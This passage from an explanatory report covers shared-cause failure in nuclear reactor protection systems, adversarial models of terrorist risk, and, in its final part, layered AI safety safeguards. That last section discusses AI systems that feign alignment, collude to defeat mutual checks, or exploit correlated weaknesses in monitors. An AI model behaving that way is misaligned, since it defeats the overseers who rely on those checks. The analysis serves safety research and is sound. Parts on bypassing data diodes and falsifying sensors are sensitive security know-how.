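### What the backup shares with the computers

For frequent faults, the protection system has its own group of sensors, while the Safety Automation System and the NCSS share a second group. EDF and AREVA considered giving each system separate sensors but judged from a preliminary estimate that sharing was acceptable. ONR required the future operator to confirm this with detailed calculations before pouring the concrete for the reactor's main safety buildings, because separate sensors might change the layout.

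Sharing sensors weakens the multiplication in the table. Suppose that each group fails on 1 demand in 10,000, the best figure that the designers planned to claim for a single sensing channel. For the two systems that share a group:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.0001 + (0.01 × 0.001) = 0.00011

The sensors contribute ten times as much to this figure as the two sets of logic. The protection system and its own sensors fail on about 2 demands in 10,000. If the two groups of sensors are independent, the probability that all three systems fail together is about 0.0002 × 0.00011, or 2.2 in 100 million. This is 22 times the result of multiplying the failure probabilities of the logic alone. An attacker who could falsify the readings from both groups of sensors would defeat all three systems without altering their logic.

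The 2013 close-out report records how the regulators and designers dealt with the main shared items. The priority modules in the table determine which command a pump or valve responds to when several systems control it.

| Shared item | Concern | Position at close-out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Many protective actions in all the systems relied on one measured quantity | Measure a second quantity or, if none is suitable, use sensors that work on different principles |
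| Signal conditioning | The same partly computer-based equipment prepared signals for all three systems | Use two different types of module |
| Priority modules | One fault could stop several systems from operating the same equipment | Use two types, both without software |
| Power and cooling | Failure of a common service could affect several systems | Accept the general approach, with more analysis and redesign to follow |
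| Test equipment | The backup's test modules had no safety class | Bring them up to Class 3 |

Adding a second type of module was not enough by itself. In some early arrangements, two divisions had one type of conditioning module and two had the other. A shared fault in one type would have left two working divisions. If technicians were maintaining one of those, only one would have remained, which is too few for a 2-of-4 vote. The designers rearranged the modules so that different safety functions used different types. The Office for Nuclear Regulation thought the same approach might improve the priority modules, which were still split between divisions, but left this for later.

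The assessors also found common parts where the designers had claimed diversity. Teleperm XS and SPPA-T2000 shared some hardware and software components, which EDF and AREVA agreed to replace or exclude. One drawing showed the backup's output passing through an interface belonging to SPPA-T2000, one of the platforms whose failure the backup was supposed to cover. ONR asked for the discrepancy to be resolved.

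ONR closed the original issue in November 2010 and the remaining actions by the end of the design assessment in 2012, although the backup's detailed design was still incomplete. It accepted the designers' methods and commitments and left much of the proof until later. This is normal when a reactor is licensed in stages, but it makes the close-out better evidence of what the designers intended than of how independent the finished systems will be.

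### Fixed circuits against an attacker

*ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2024) describes resilience to cyber attack as a benefit that emerged in the decade after the assessment, and says this benefit alone makes a compelling case for the backup. The argument for the backup in 2009 was about reliability, although RI-UKEPR-002 also cited a security principle against sending data from less important systems to safety systems.

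Someone who reaches a computer over a network may be able to replace its program, but to change the backup's fixed circuits, somebody has to go to the cabinet and replace a part, move a wire or turn an adjustment. Blocking the backup's vote in this way would mean disabling three of four physically separate divisions. An AI that controlled every computer in the plant would still need a person or a robot to make these changes.

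However, the attacker might have easier ways to make the backup ineffective. Some modern sensors contain software, and the 2012 design left open the possibility of connecting such sensors to a maintenance network. If someone falsified the sensors' calibration, as Langner thinks happened at Natanz, the backup's circuits would work correctly but receive false readings. Engineers therefore have to protect the sensors to the same standard as the rest of the backup.

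The Safety Automation System sends the NCSS a "life signal" to indicate that SPPA-T2000 is working, which helps determine when operators can switch to the backup's controls. A crashed computer stops sending such a signal, but one that an attacker has altered may keep sending it. The backup's automatic functions should still work, but the operators might take longer to realise they need its manual controls.

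A compromised computer could also send a valve the opposite of the backup's command, and the priority rules would then determine what the valve did. The computer could not stop a trip this way once the trip breakers had opened.

The designers used a risk assessment based on accidents to help choose the backup's functions. An attacker could look for an event that the assessment treated as too rare to need a hardwired response. ONR's description of the backup as a "guarantee" is therefore too strong. The backup greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve through software alone, but only for the events it covers and only if its measurements are sound.

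France's solution makes the difference between reliability and security clearer. Regulators in Britain, France and Finland had objected to the original design. Construction at Flamanville 3 was further advanced, so its designers duplicated some safety functions across the two existing digital systems instead of adding a hardwired one. ONR says this achieved a similar outcome. That is plausible for accidental software faults, but less convincing for an attacker who can rewrite both systems, because Flamanville's extra protection is also software.

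### What a one-way link stops

The designers replaced a two-way connection between the protection system and the reactor's control system with a link that only carries data out of the protection system. They also removed a two-way network connection to Class 3 systems. A few individual wires still brought signals in, and EDF and AREVA had to show that none of these could stop the protection system from working. They removed one of them, which carried a test signal for an emergency feedwater pump.

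A hardware one-way link, or data diode, physically limits data to one direction. In a common design, a transmitter sends data as pulses of light along an optical fibre to a detector. The receiving side has no light source connected to the link and the sending side has no detector, so changing the software at either end cannot create a return path. A firewall can also be set to allow traffic in only one direction, but somebody can change the settings or get them wrong, as happened at Petro Rabigh.

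Ordinary network protocols rely on acknowledgements from the receiver, which cannot be sent back over a one-way link. A computer on the sending side therefore collects the data, acknowledges it locally and sends it across with sequence numbers and error-checking codes. A computer on the receiving side reassembles it. If a message is missing, the receiver can detect the gap but cannot request a repeat, so the sender may transmit everything more than once.

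An outward-only link prevents a remote attacker from using that connection to send commands to the protection system. Malicious software already inside could still follow the instructions it arrived with, but its controller could not use the link to send new ones when the operators did something unexpected. This would handicap an attacker that relied on adapting quickly.

Several things can get past or around the link:

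- False data can flow outwards. If someone has altered the protection system, the link will carry its false readings to the operators. If the attacker controls the receiving computer, true readings can cross the link and be falsified there.
- Staff can bring malicious software in on a USB stick or laptop. Closing the network route may even increase this risk, because updates then have to arrive by hand.
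- A maintenance computer may connect directly to the protected side. EDF and AREVA confirmed that a service unit would not be connected during operation, but technicians must connect such equipment at some point to use it.
- Someone at the cabinet can reverse the device, bypass it with another cable or tamper with the equipment behind it.

Outgoing data can also help an attacker choose when to strike, for instance by revealing which division is out for maintenance. Operators should limit the data they send out, even over a one-way link.

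### Drawbacks of hardwired equipment

Hardwired systems have practical disadvantages, and some engineers would rather put the effort into better software. Fewer engineers now learn to design and repair them. Manufacturers may stop making a particular relay or transistor long before a plant closes, and a replacement that looks equivalent may behave differently. But digital equipment also becomes obsolete. One version of SPPA-T2000 did so during the British assessment, before construction of the reactor began, and the designers had to switch to a newer one.

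Fixed circuits are also best suited to simple tasks. The EPR's protection system can trip the reactor when it calculates that the fuel is too close to losing effective contact with its cooling water. Such calculations would be difficult to reproduce with transistors and amplifiers. Each function added to a backup makes it less simple and gives engineers more circuits to test and maintain. A short list of functions is therefore sensible, but the designers have to choose them well.

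Computers can test themselves continuously, whereas a fault in older hardwired equipment may go unnoticed until a technician tests it. UNICORN's switching signals reduce this problem, but technicians must still test the system periodically from sensor to actuator. During some of these tests, they block the final command so that the equipment doesn't start, and somebody could leave the backup disabled afterwards, by mistake or on purpose. Self-tests can also go wrong, as they did in the identical controllers at Turkey Point.

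Field-programmable gate arrays are a borderline case. These chips can process signals without running a program, so suppliers may present them as hardware. But engineers describe their circuits in a programming-like language and use software to turn it into the chip's configuration. A mistake or a deliberately hidden flaw in that software could end up in the chip.

Programming permanently fixes the connections in some of these chips. A second kind stores its configuration in rewritable memory, and a third loads it each time it starts. Once installed, the first kind offers much of the security benefit of a fixed circuit, though its design tools still need protection. The other two can be reprogrammed unless additional hardware prevents it. For security, whether anyone can change a device's behaviour without physically replacing a part matters more than whether its supplier calls it hardware.

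### Hinkley Point C and the Rolls-Royce SMR

At Hinkley Point C, the backup needed more building space and cooling, and the work proved harder than EDF and AREVA had expected. In January 2024 EDF's project company, NNB GenCo, announced higher costs and a longer schedule. It said meeting British regulations had required 7,000 design changes, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. The Office for Nuclear Regulation could not identify all 7,000 changes and concluded that nuclear safety regulation accounted for only a small percentage of the earlier changes.

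NNB GenCo considered the control and instrumentation changes among the most costly. Later work on ventilation was connected with an increase in the protection system's cabinets from 18 to 36 and an extra floor on two safeguard buildings. Under British law, the company could have argued that the cost of the backup was grossly disproportionate to its benefit, but it did not. The overall arrangement of the systems has changed little since 2012. The plant has not yet operated, so there is no operating experience of the British backup.

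Rolls-Royce SMR Limited, which is developing a smaller reactor of 470 megawatts, has included a hardwired system from an early stage. Its hardwired diverse protection system is Class 1, the higher class, and its reactor protection system is Class 2. In the EPR, the main computer-based protection system is Class 1 and the hardwired backup is Class 2.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) calls the use of this hardwired system an "exemplar" of secure design. ONR judged that it considerably reduces the risk that a cyber attack could lead to unacceptable radiological consequences. The July 2024 assessment covered the basic concept but not the detailed design, and the company still had to complete a third, more detailed step. ONR also thought that the company's method for assigning levels of security might not fit consistently with the safety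 classes.

The most useful commitment may be Rolls-Royce SMR's undertaking to develop a method for checking whether its claims of independence between systems still hold after a foreseeable cyber attack. For the EPR, the equivalent analysis would have to cover the sensors that the NCSS shares with the Safety Automation System. If one attacker could both falsify those sensors' readings and disable the main protection system, the hardwired backup would no longer count as independent for that attack.

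## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: probability models against models of a choosing attacker

A plant usually can't remove every weakness its channels share, so somebody has to decide which to fix first. Safety engineers would normally start with the one that causes the most failures. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a method from reactor safety to assess the risk of terrorists using biological weapons. The scientists who reviewed the assessment objected that reactor components fail by chance, whereas terrorists choose what to do. In the dispute that followed, one side wanted experts to estimate attackers' choices, and the other wanted to calculate them from what attackers could achieve.

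### Terrorists in an event tree

DHS's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The contractor, Battelle Memorial Institute, built the assessment around an event tree. Unlike a fault tree, an event tree works forwards from a starting event and branches wherever more than one outcome is possible. According to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, this tree had 17 stages. At five of them, the defenders had a chance to stop or detect the attack. The other twelve were terrorists' decisions, such as which target to attack and which agent to use.

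Experts gave every branch a probability, including the branches that stood for decisions. If s is a scenario (one complete path through the tree), p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of its branches, and C(s) is the expected number of deaths, then:

P(s) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

risk = Σ P(s) × C(s)

Each branch's probability could depend on earlier branches, so the tree for a single biological agent could need more than 5,000 probabilities. A typical scenario had a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people.

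### The reviewers' objections

A committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and reported in 2008. Its main objection was that the probabilities assigned to terrorists' choices did not depend on the consequences of those choices. If scientists learned that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated consequences, C(s), would rise, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay the same. The probabilities were also static, although terrorists can watch the defenders and change their plans. The committee concluded that the probabilities of an adversary's choices should be outputs of the analysis rather than inputs.

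Five of its members gave a plainer account in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagined applying the same method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and planes as weapons. Multiplying these probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant.

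This comparison makes event trees look slightly worse than they are. Dividing the future into many scenarios makes each one improbable, but their probabilities still add up to the same total. The more serious problem is that experts may assign most of the probability to attacks that a competent terrorist would reject.

The committee also found more ordinary mistakes. DHS had divided all the results by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks added up to 1. A new detection system that cut expected deaths from every agent to a third would not have changed any published figure. A formula for repeated attacks was also wrong. If terrorists who have succeeded once have a 0.9 chance of getting away with each further attack, they will carry out 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, attacks on average before they are stopped, but the formula gave 1.25.

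The National Academies report *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it.

### The case for estimating attack probabilities

DHS said in Department of Homeland Security's *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* that it greatly valued the review, but it disputed the conclusion that event trees and attack probabilities were unsuitable. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, published a fuller defence. They start from a common formula for the risk of terrorism:

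risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C

Here P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and C is the loss from a successful attack. They accept that P(A) is the hardest to estimate, but point out that governments already rely on such judgements, expressed in words.

Describing a probability in words can hide disagreement that numbers would at least reveal. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. Readers at the State Department had understood something much lower, and Kent's co-authors had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

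Ezell and colleagues also answer the objection that attackers adapt. They argue that experts can estimate probabilities for the present defences and revise them when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and using conditional probabilities for natural hazards or engineered systems. They add that decision makers may need to see both the old and the revised figures, because it is often impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence. They recommend using several kinds of model and don't claim that event trees are sufficient.

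This is a reasonable argument for using probability to describe the present. It is a less convincing argument for using probability to choose between defences, because each defence changes the attacker's incentives. Experts would have to revise their estimates for each one, and they are unlikely to do this consistently when a tree contains thousands of probabilities.

### Attackers who do research first

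Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that there is a fundamental difference, because an attacker may react to the estimate. Suppose that experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too difficult. The third attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong.

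Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may also learn things the defender does not know. Brown and Cox give an example with two attack plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against B, which would reduce the deaths from a successful B attack to 100,000, or split it between the two plans, which would reduce the deaths from a successful attack of either kind to 200,000.

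An attacker who has to guess will choose B. But one who can find out beforehand whether B would work will use B if it would work and try A if it wouldn't. Against this second attacker, spending everything on B saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves (0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000), or 576,000.

The table gives the expected deaths that remain in these two cases and in a third, where the attacker can investigate both plans and prefers A if both would work.

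| What the attacker can find out beforehand | Expected deaths if the defender protects only against B | Expected deaths if the defender splits the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the budget is the worse choice against an attacker who has to guess, but its worst result is much better. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of "robust" decision when the defender can't tell what the attacker will learn. Let d be a defence, a an attack, L(a, d) the loss that follows, and U the set of attack probabilities that the defender cannot rule out. The defender then chooses:

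the d that minimises [the largest value of Σ P(a) × L(a, d), over all P in U]

The intruders at Petro Rabigh had months to do this sort of research, so the first row of the table would have been a poor guide in that case.

Records of past attacks can mislead for a similar reason. Brown and Cox invented these success rates for two types of attack:

| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
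| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for either group. Its total looks low only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the B attacks. A defender who sees only the totals will strengthen the defences against A, and if that pushes everybody towards B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

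Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had merely "repackaged" limitations that the 2010 article already admitted. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that Ezell had not refuted any of their technical points. Both replies have some merit. The 2010 article does acknowledge adaptive attackers, but acknowledging them does not show how to choose a defence against them.

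### Calculating the attacker's choice

The alternative is to model an attacker who chooses the attack. The simplest way to do this in an event tree is to replace the probabilities at each terrorist decision with a rule that selects the most damaging branch. Accidents and uncertain outcomes keep their probabilities. The expected loss at each decision is then the maximum across the branches instead of the average, as it was for an attacker who chooses a program's input.

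Defender–attacker models add the defender's decision. The defender moves first and the attacker sees the result:

the defender chooses d to minimise [the largest L(a, d) that the attacker can cause]

or, in symbols, min over d of max over a of L(a, d).

Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a three-stage version called defender–attacker–defender. It has these steps:

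1. The defender spends a limited budget on protection, w.
2. The attacker sees w and chooses an attack, x, within limited resources, such as a maximum number of teams.
3. The defender runs what is left of the system as well as possible, through operating decisions y.

If c(y) is the cost of running the system, including the cost of any demand it cannot meet, the model solves:

min over w of [max over x of (min over y of c(y))]

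The protection in step 1 limits the attacks possible in step 2, and the attack limits the operating decisions left in step 3. For a reactor, w might be separate maintenance tools, x the equipment an attacker alters, and y the operators' attempts to cool the fuel with whatever still works. The cost would be the damage to the fuel.

The model assumes that the attacker understands the system perfectly. Brown and colleagues defend this as prudent, because an attacker who understands it less well cannot do more damage than the model predicts. They also found in exercises that public sources often contained everything needed to plan a devastating attack.

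Their models also show why a ranked list of things to protect can fail, because the best pair may not include the best single choice. A town with one bomb-disposal truck should probably keep it in the centre, but a town with two may do better with both somewhere else. Similarly, a plant that can afford two fixes should compare pairs of fixes, since the best single fix may do little if the attacker can easily switch to another route.

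*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to protect several sites against chance and against an adversary. When each unit of money reduces the damage by a fixed amount, a defender protecting against chance should concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, while one protecting against an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

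Suppose a company has six units of protection to divide between two sites, and each unit reduces the damage at one site by 1. An accident would cause damage of 10 at the north site, with a probability of 0.1, and damage of 8 at the south site, with a probability of 0.4. The company minimizes the expected damage from accidents by putting all six units in the south, which leaves (0.1 × 10) + (0.4 × 2), or 1.8. But an attacker could then cause damage of 10 in the north. If the company puts four units in the north and two in the south, no single attack can cause damage of more than 6, but the expected damage from accidents rises to 3. Protecting a system against attackers can therefore make it less safe against accidents when both kinds of protection come out of the same budget.

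### Two shared weaknesses and one budget

The same conflict can arise in protecting a reactor's trip system and its backup. Suppose both run the same software and technicians maintain both with the same laptop. Either the software or the laptop could make both systems fail, but the software does so by accident 100 times as often. An attack through the software succeeds with probability 0.05, and one through the laptop with probability 0.6. The plant can afford to fix only the software or the laptop.

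The accident record clearly favours fixing the software, because this removes about 99% of the accidental joint failures. But even if the fix closes the software route completely, the attacker can still use the laptop and succeed with probability 0.6. Fixing the laptop reduces its figure to 0.02. The attacker then switches to the software, where the probability is 0.05. In symbols:

- fix the software: max(0, 0.6) = 0.6
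- fix the laptop: max(0.05, 0.02) = 0.05

An event tree would give a different answer if its experts assumed that attacks would come through the two routes in the same proportions as accidents. Before either fix, its estimate of the probability of a successful attack would be [(100 × 0.05) + (1 × 0.6)]/101, or about 0.055. Fixing the software would reduce the estimate to about 0.006, while fixing the laptop would reduce it only to about 0.05. These weights are wrong because a competent attacker has no reason to copy the accident record.

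The plant still has to consider accidents. Suppose that the software causes a joint failure once in 10,000 years and the laptop once in a million, and that attackers try f times a year. If each fix eliminates its own accidents, the yearly frequency of joint failures will be:

- after fixing the software: 0.000001 + 0.6f
- after fixing the laptop: 0.0001 + 0.05f

The two are equal when f is about 0.00018, or one attempt in roughly 5,600 years. If attempts are more frequent than that, the plant should fix the laptop. Attack frequencies are very hard to estimate. Experts have put the annual probability of nuclear terrorism anywhere from one in three billion to more than one in two. But the plant doesn't need an accurate estimate to make this decision, only a judgement about whether the frequency is above or below the threshold.

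### Probabilities for what the attacker wants and believes

The attacker in this example knows about both routes, which may be too pessimistic. In 2009 David Ríos Insua, Jesús Rios and David Banks proposed a compromise called adversarial risk analysis. The defender still uses probabilities, but applies them to what the attacker wants and believes, then works out what such an attacker would do. Banks had sat on the committee that criticised DHS, and Rios and Rios Insua later cited Brown and Cox's warning against modelling terrorists' actions essentially as random events.

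Let U be the value that the attacker places on an outcome, and Q the attacker's own beliefs about which outcome will follow. For each defence d, the attacker prefers:

a*(d) = the attack a with the largest Σ Q(outcome | a, d) × U(outcome)

The defender doesn't know U or Q, so a*(d) is uncertain. The defender considers many possible attackers, finds the best attack for each, and weights the results by how plausible each attacker is. This gives P(a | d), the probability of attack a if the defender chooses d. Then:

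risk(d) = Σ P(a | d) × P(success | a, d)

P(a | d) plays the same role as the experts' estimates in an event tree, but it changes automatically when the defence changes.

Suppose that the attacker knows of the laptop route with probability 0.7 and otherwise uses the software. Before either fix, the risk is:

(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.42 + 0.015 = 0.435

The table compares the three ways of estimating the chance that an attack succeeds.

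| Model of the attacker | No fix | Fix the software | Fix the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree with weights from the accident record | 0.055 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| Attacker who knows both routes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Attacker who knows of the laptop with probability 0.7 | 0.435 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The last column assumes that an attacker who knows of the laptop also learns that the plant has fixed it. If the fix stays secret, such an attacker may still try the laptop, and the risk falls slightly, to (0.7 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.05), or 0.029. The plant does not have to rely on this secrecy.

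The figure of 0.7 is a guess, so let k be the probability that the attacker knows of the laptop. The risk after the software fix is then 0.6k, which is less than 0.05 only if k is below about 0.083. On attack risk alone, the plant should therefore fix the laptop unless it is more than 90% sure that the attacker doesn't know of it.

### Applications to nuclear plants and other infrastructure

Event trees still have some support in nuclear security. A later National Academies study of nuclear plants and spent fuel storage found that event trees could help analysts explore attack scenarios systematically, and that experts could describe how adversaries would adapt to new defences. It warned that the list of scenarios might be incomplete and that the experts' estimates would be subjective and very uncertain. The study's position is closer to that of Ezell and colleagues than the 2008 committee's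 was, though exploring scenarios is a less demanding use of event trees than ranking investments.

Most of the work on defender–attacker–defender models described here concerns networks. *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (Alderson, Brown and colleagues, 2011) uses a transport system as its example, and the 2006 article covers the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, border patrols at Yuma, Arizona, and an electricity grid. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments* (Brown, Carlyle and Wood), an appendix to the committee's report, adapts the method to bioterrorism. Gerald Brown was a member of that committee, so its praise for the technique is not an independent endorsement.

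These methods suit networks because engineers can calculate how much electricity or oil will still flow after any given loss. A reactor's fault trees could serve a similar purpose, and security analysts who identify target sets already assume that the attacker chooses. A defender–attacker model would also let planners compare the benefits of different fixes within one budget. To be useful for digital equipment, it would need an inventory of shared tools and software, and estimates of how hard each is to compromise. Tests by mock attackers might supply those estimates.

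### Unknown aims, mistakes and missing options

The defender may not know what the attacker wants. The 2008 committee assumed that terrorists wanted to maximise whatever the United States wanted to minimise, and noted that the defender would do better than predicted if the terrorists had some other aim. This is true if the model measures every kind of damage that matters. A model that counts only damage to the fuel would leave out attacks meant to force repeated shutdowns, and defences based on it might do nothing to prevent them.

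In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier dealt more directly with unknown aims when they studied how to divide a defence budget among ten American urban areas. They assigned probabilities to how much the attacker valued various features of a target, and allowed for features that mattered to the attacker but were unknown to the defender. This is more realistic than assuming that the attacker's aims exactly mirror the defender's, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the unknown features.

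Real attackers are also less rational than the ones in these models. They misunderstand their targets, as Triton's bugs showed, and sometimes choose a familiar method over a better one. Such attackers will not exceed a worst-case model's estimate, but defenses based on it may waste money. In Brown and Cox's example, splitting the budget causes 60,000 more deaths on average if the attacker has to guess. Adversarial risk analysis can include less rational attackers, but this requires more estimates that nobody can check.

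An attacker who thinks of something the analysts missed is more dangerous, because the maximum covers only the attacks on the list. Suppose a third route into both channels, through a shared calibration gauge, would succeed with probability 0.5. After fixing the laptop, the staff believe the worst attack has a 0.05 chance of success, when the true figure is 0.5. Calling the calculation a worst case may even make them less inclined to look for other routes.

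The committee recommended red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win, partly to find what the defenders have overlooked. It cautioned that these exercises reveal weaknesses but do not directly show which defence is the best investment. They are also limited by the participants' imagination, which is a serious problem if the real adversary is more inventive.

Brown and Cox would put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand or recover from damage whatever its cause. Suppose the plant spends its money on an independent pressure gauge instead of fixing the laptop. If the gauge lets the operators recognise nine out of ten successful attacks in time to trip the reactor by hand, the laptop attack's chance of causing harm falls from 0.6 to 0.06, slightly worse than the 0.05 that the laptop fix seemed to offer. But the gauge also cuts the chance of harm through the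 third route from 0.5 to 0.05, even though nobody knew that route existed.

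## AI systems as the adversary: the dispute over layered safeguards

AI developers also combine several safeguards, hoping they will not all fail at once. OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles, and Google DeepMind cites it in its plans against misuse. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines whether the layers are independent enough for this to work. The analysis, first released as a preprint in October 2025, drew the objection that such independence means little if the AI is the adversary.

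### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 will all fail together 1 time in 10 billion if they are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always fail under the same conditions. To see which case is closer to the truth, Dung, a philosopher, and Mai, a machine learning researcher, chose seven techniques for alignment, which means making an AI behave as its developers intend. They then listed seven general failure modes:

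1. The technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers do not use it.
2. AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
3. The model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals (deceptive alignment).
4. Several AI systems collude against the people who rely on them to check one another.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment).
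6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
7. The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way, for instance by behaving well only in situations that resemble the training.

The table gives their verdicts, using the numbers in the list.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours what they prefer | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 | None |
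| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | None |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | None |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 3, 7 | None |
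| Scientist AI | The AI explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2, 4 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 1, 7 | None |

The three cheapest techniques, at the top of the table, share five failure modes, any one of which might defeat all three at once. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these techniques is very risky. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that defeats both. They also suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue expensive techniques such as Scientist AI.

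Dung and Mai's verdicts are provisional, and some are debatable. For example, they mark iterated amplification in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both. They also left out monitoring and other controls on a finished AI, which are the closest equivalent to a reactor's protection system. Their analysis is therefore more about whether an AI will become an adversary than about whether anyone could withstand it.

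### Can an adversary bring the failures together?

When the online magazine Foom presented the preprint on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader objected that an intelligent adversary can make normally uncorrelated failures coincide. The reader concluded that studying the correlations "doesn't matter", except perhaps for current systems, and that AI safety should learn only from fields that face intelligent opponents. The article's author accepted this as a valid criticism.

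The pairing that Dung and Mai recommend, representation engineering with debate, shows why the objection is serious. Deceptive alignment defeats only the first, and collusion only the second. Suppose that each condition has a 1 in 10 chance of arising. If they are independent, both will arise 1 time in 100. But an AI that hides its aims has an obvious reason to collude with a debating partner that shares them, so the chance that both conditions arise and both techniques fail could be close to 1 in 10.

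The reader still goes too far in dismissing the correlations. Where safeguards share a failure mode, an adversary needs only one attack, so shared failure modes are a sensible place to start fixing things. The analysis also covers more than accidents, because deception and collusion already assume an adversarial AI. An adversary can't produce every condition at will. For example, whether work is easier to judge than to produce depends mostly on the work. Nuclear engineering also includes security analysts who study intelligent opponents and identify target sets.

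OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, develops a related objection. A sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one very strong layer may be worth more. Consumer antivirus programs will not stop a government's hackers, however many of them somebody installs. Let c be the attacker's skill, and b the skill needed to pass a given layer. If all the layers test the same skill, then:

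P(attacker passes every layer) = P(c is greater than the largest b)

If three layers have the same weaknesses and 1 attacker in 10 can pass one of them, then 1 in 10 can pass all three. A single layer that only 1 attacker in 100 can pass would be ten times better. But if the three weak layers required unrelated skills, only 1 attacker in 1,000 would pass them all, so together they would stop more attackers than the strong layer. The choice between many layers and one therefore depends on whether the layers have the same weaknesses, which is close to the question Dung and Mai were asking.

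A commenter replied that safety engineers add barriers because even a good one may have holes, but do not treat this as a reason to accept weak ones. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice, but also accepted that a layer too weak to stop an attack may delay it, make it require more resources or raise an alarm. At a reactor, even a short delay could help if it gave operators time to trip the plant by hand.

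### How often different models make the same mistake

A plant might try to get layers with different weaknesses by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Among another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong.

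More accurate models shared more errors. In the smaller set, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 percentage points more often when wrong, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. In the larger set, the corresponding increases were 5 and 7 points. Using models from different companies therefore helps, but two highly accurate ones may still be less diverse than a buyer expects.

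This can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others often outvoted it.

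Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The typical figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but it comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. An event that surprises everyone also raises the correlation among any forecasters, human or AI. Similarly, comparing models with random guessing on multiple-choice tests makes their shared errors look more unusual than they are, since a tempting wrong answer would attract many people too.

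Even so, *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit that attributes the overlap between models to common training data, similar alignment methods and distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. The audit also found that one model was more likely to wrongly approve another's work when the dependence between them was greater. A plant that uses one model to review another would therefore want to know how closely the two are related. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a fingerprinting method that sorted 58 models into families with 94% accuracy, without access to their training data. The method could reveal that a supplier's "independent" reviewer is closely related to the model under review, although models from different families may still make the same mistakes.

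### Counting copies of one model

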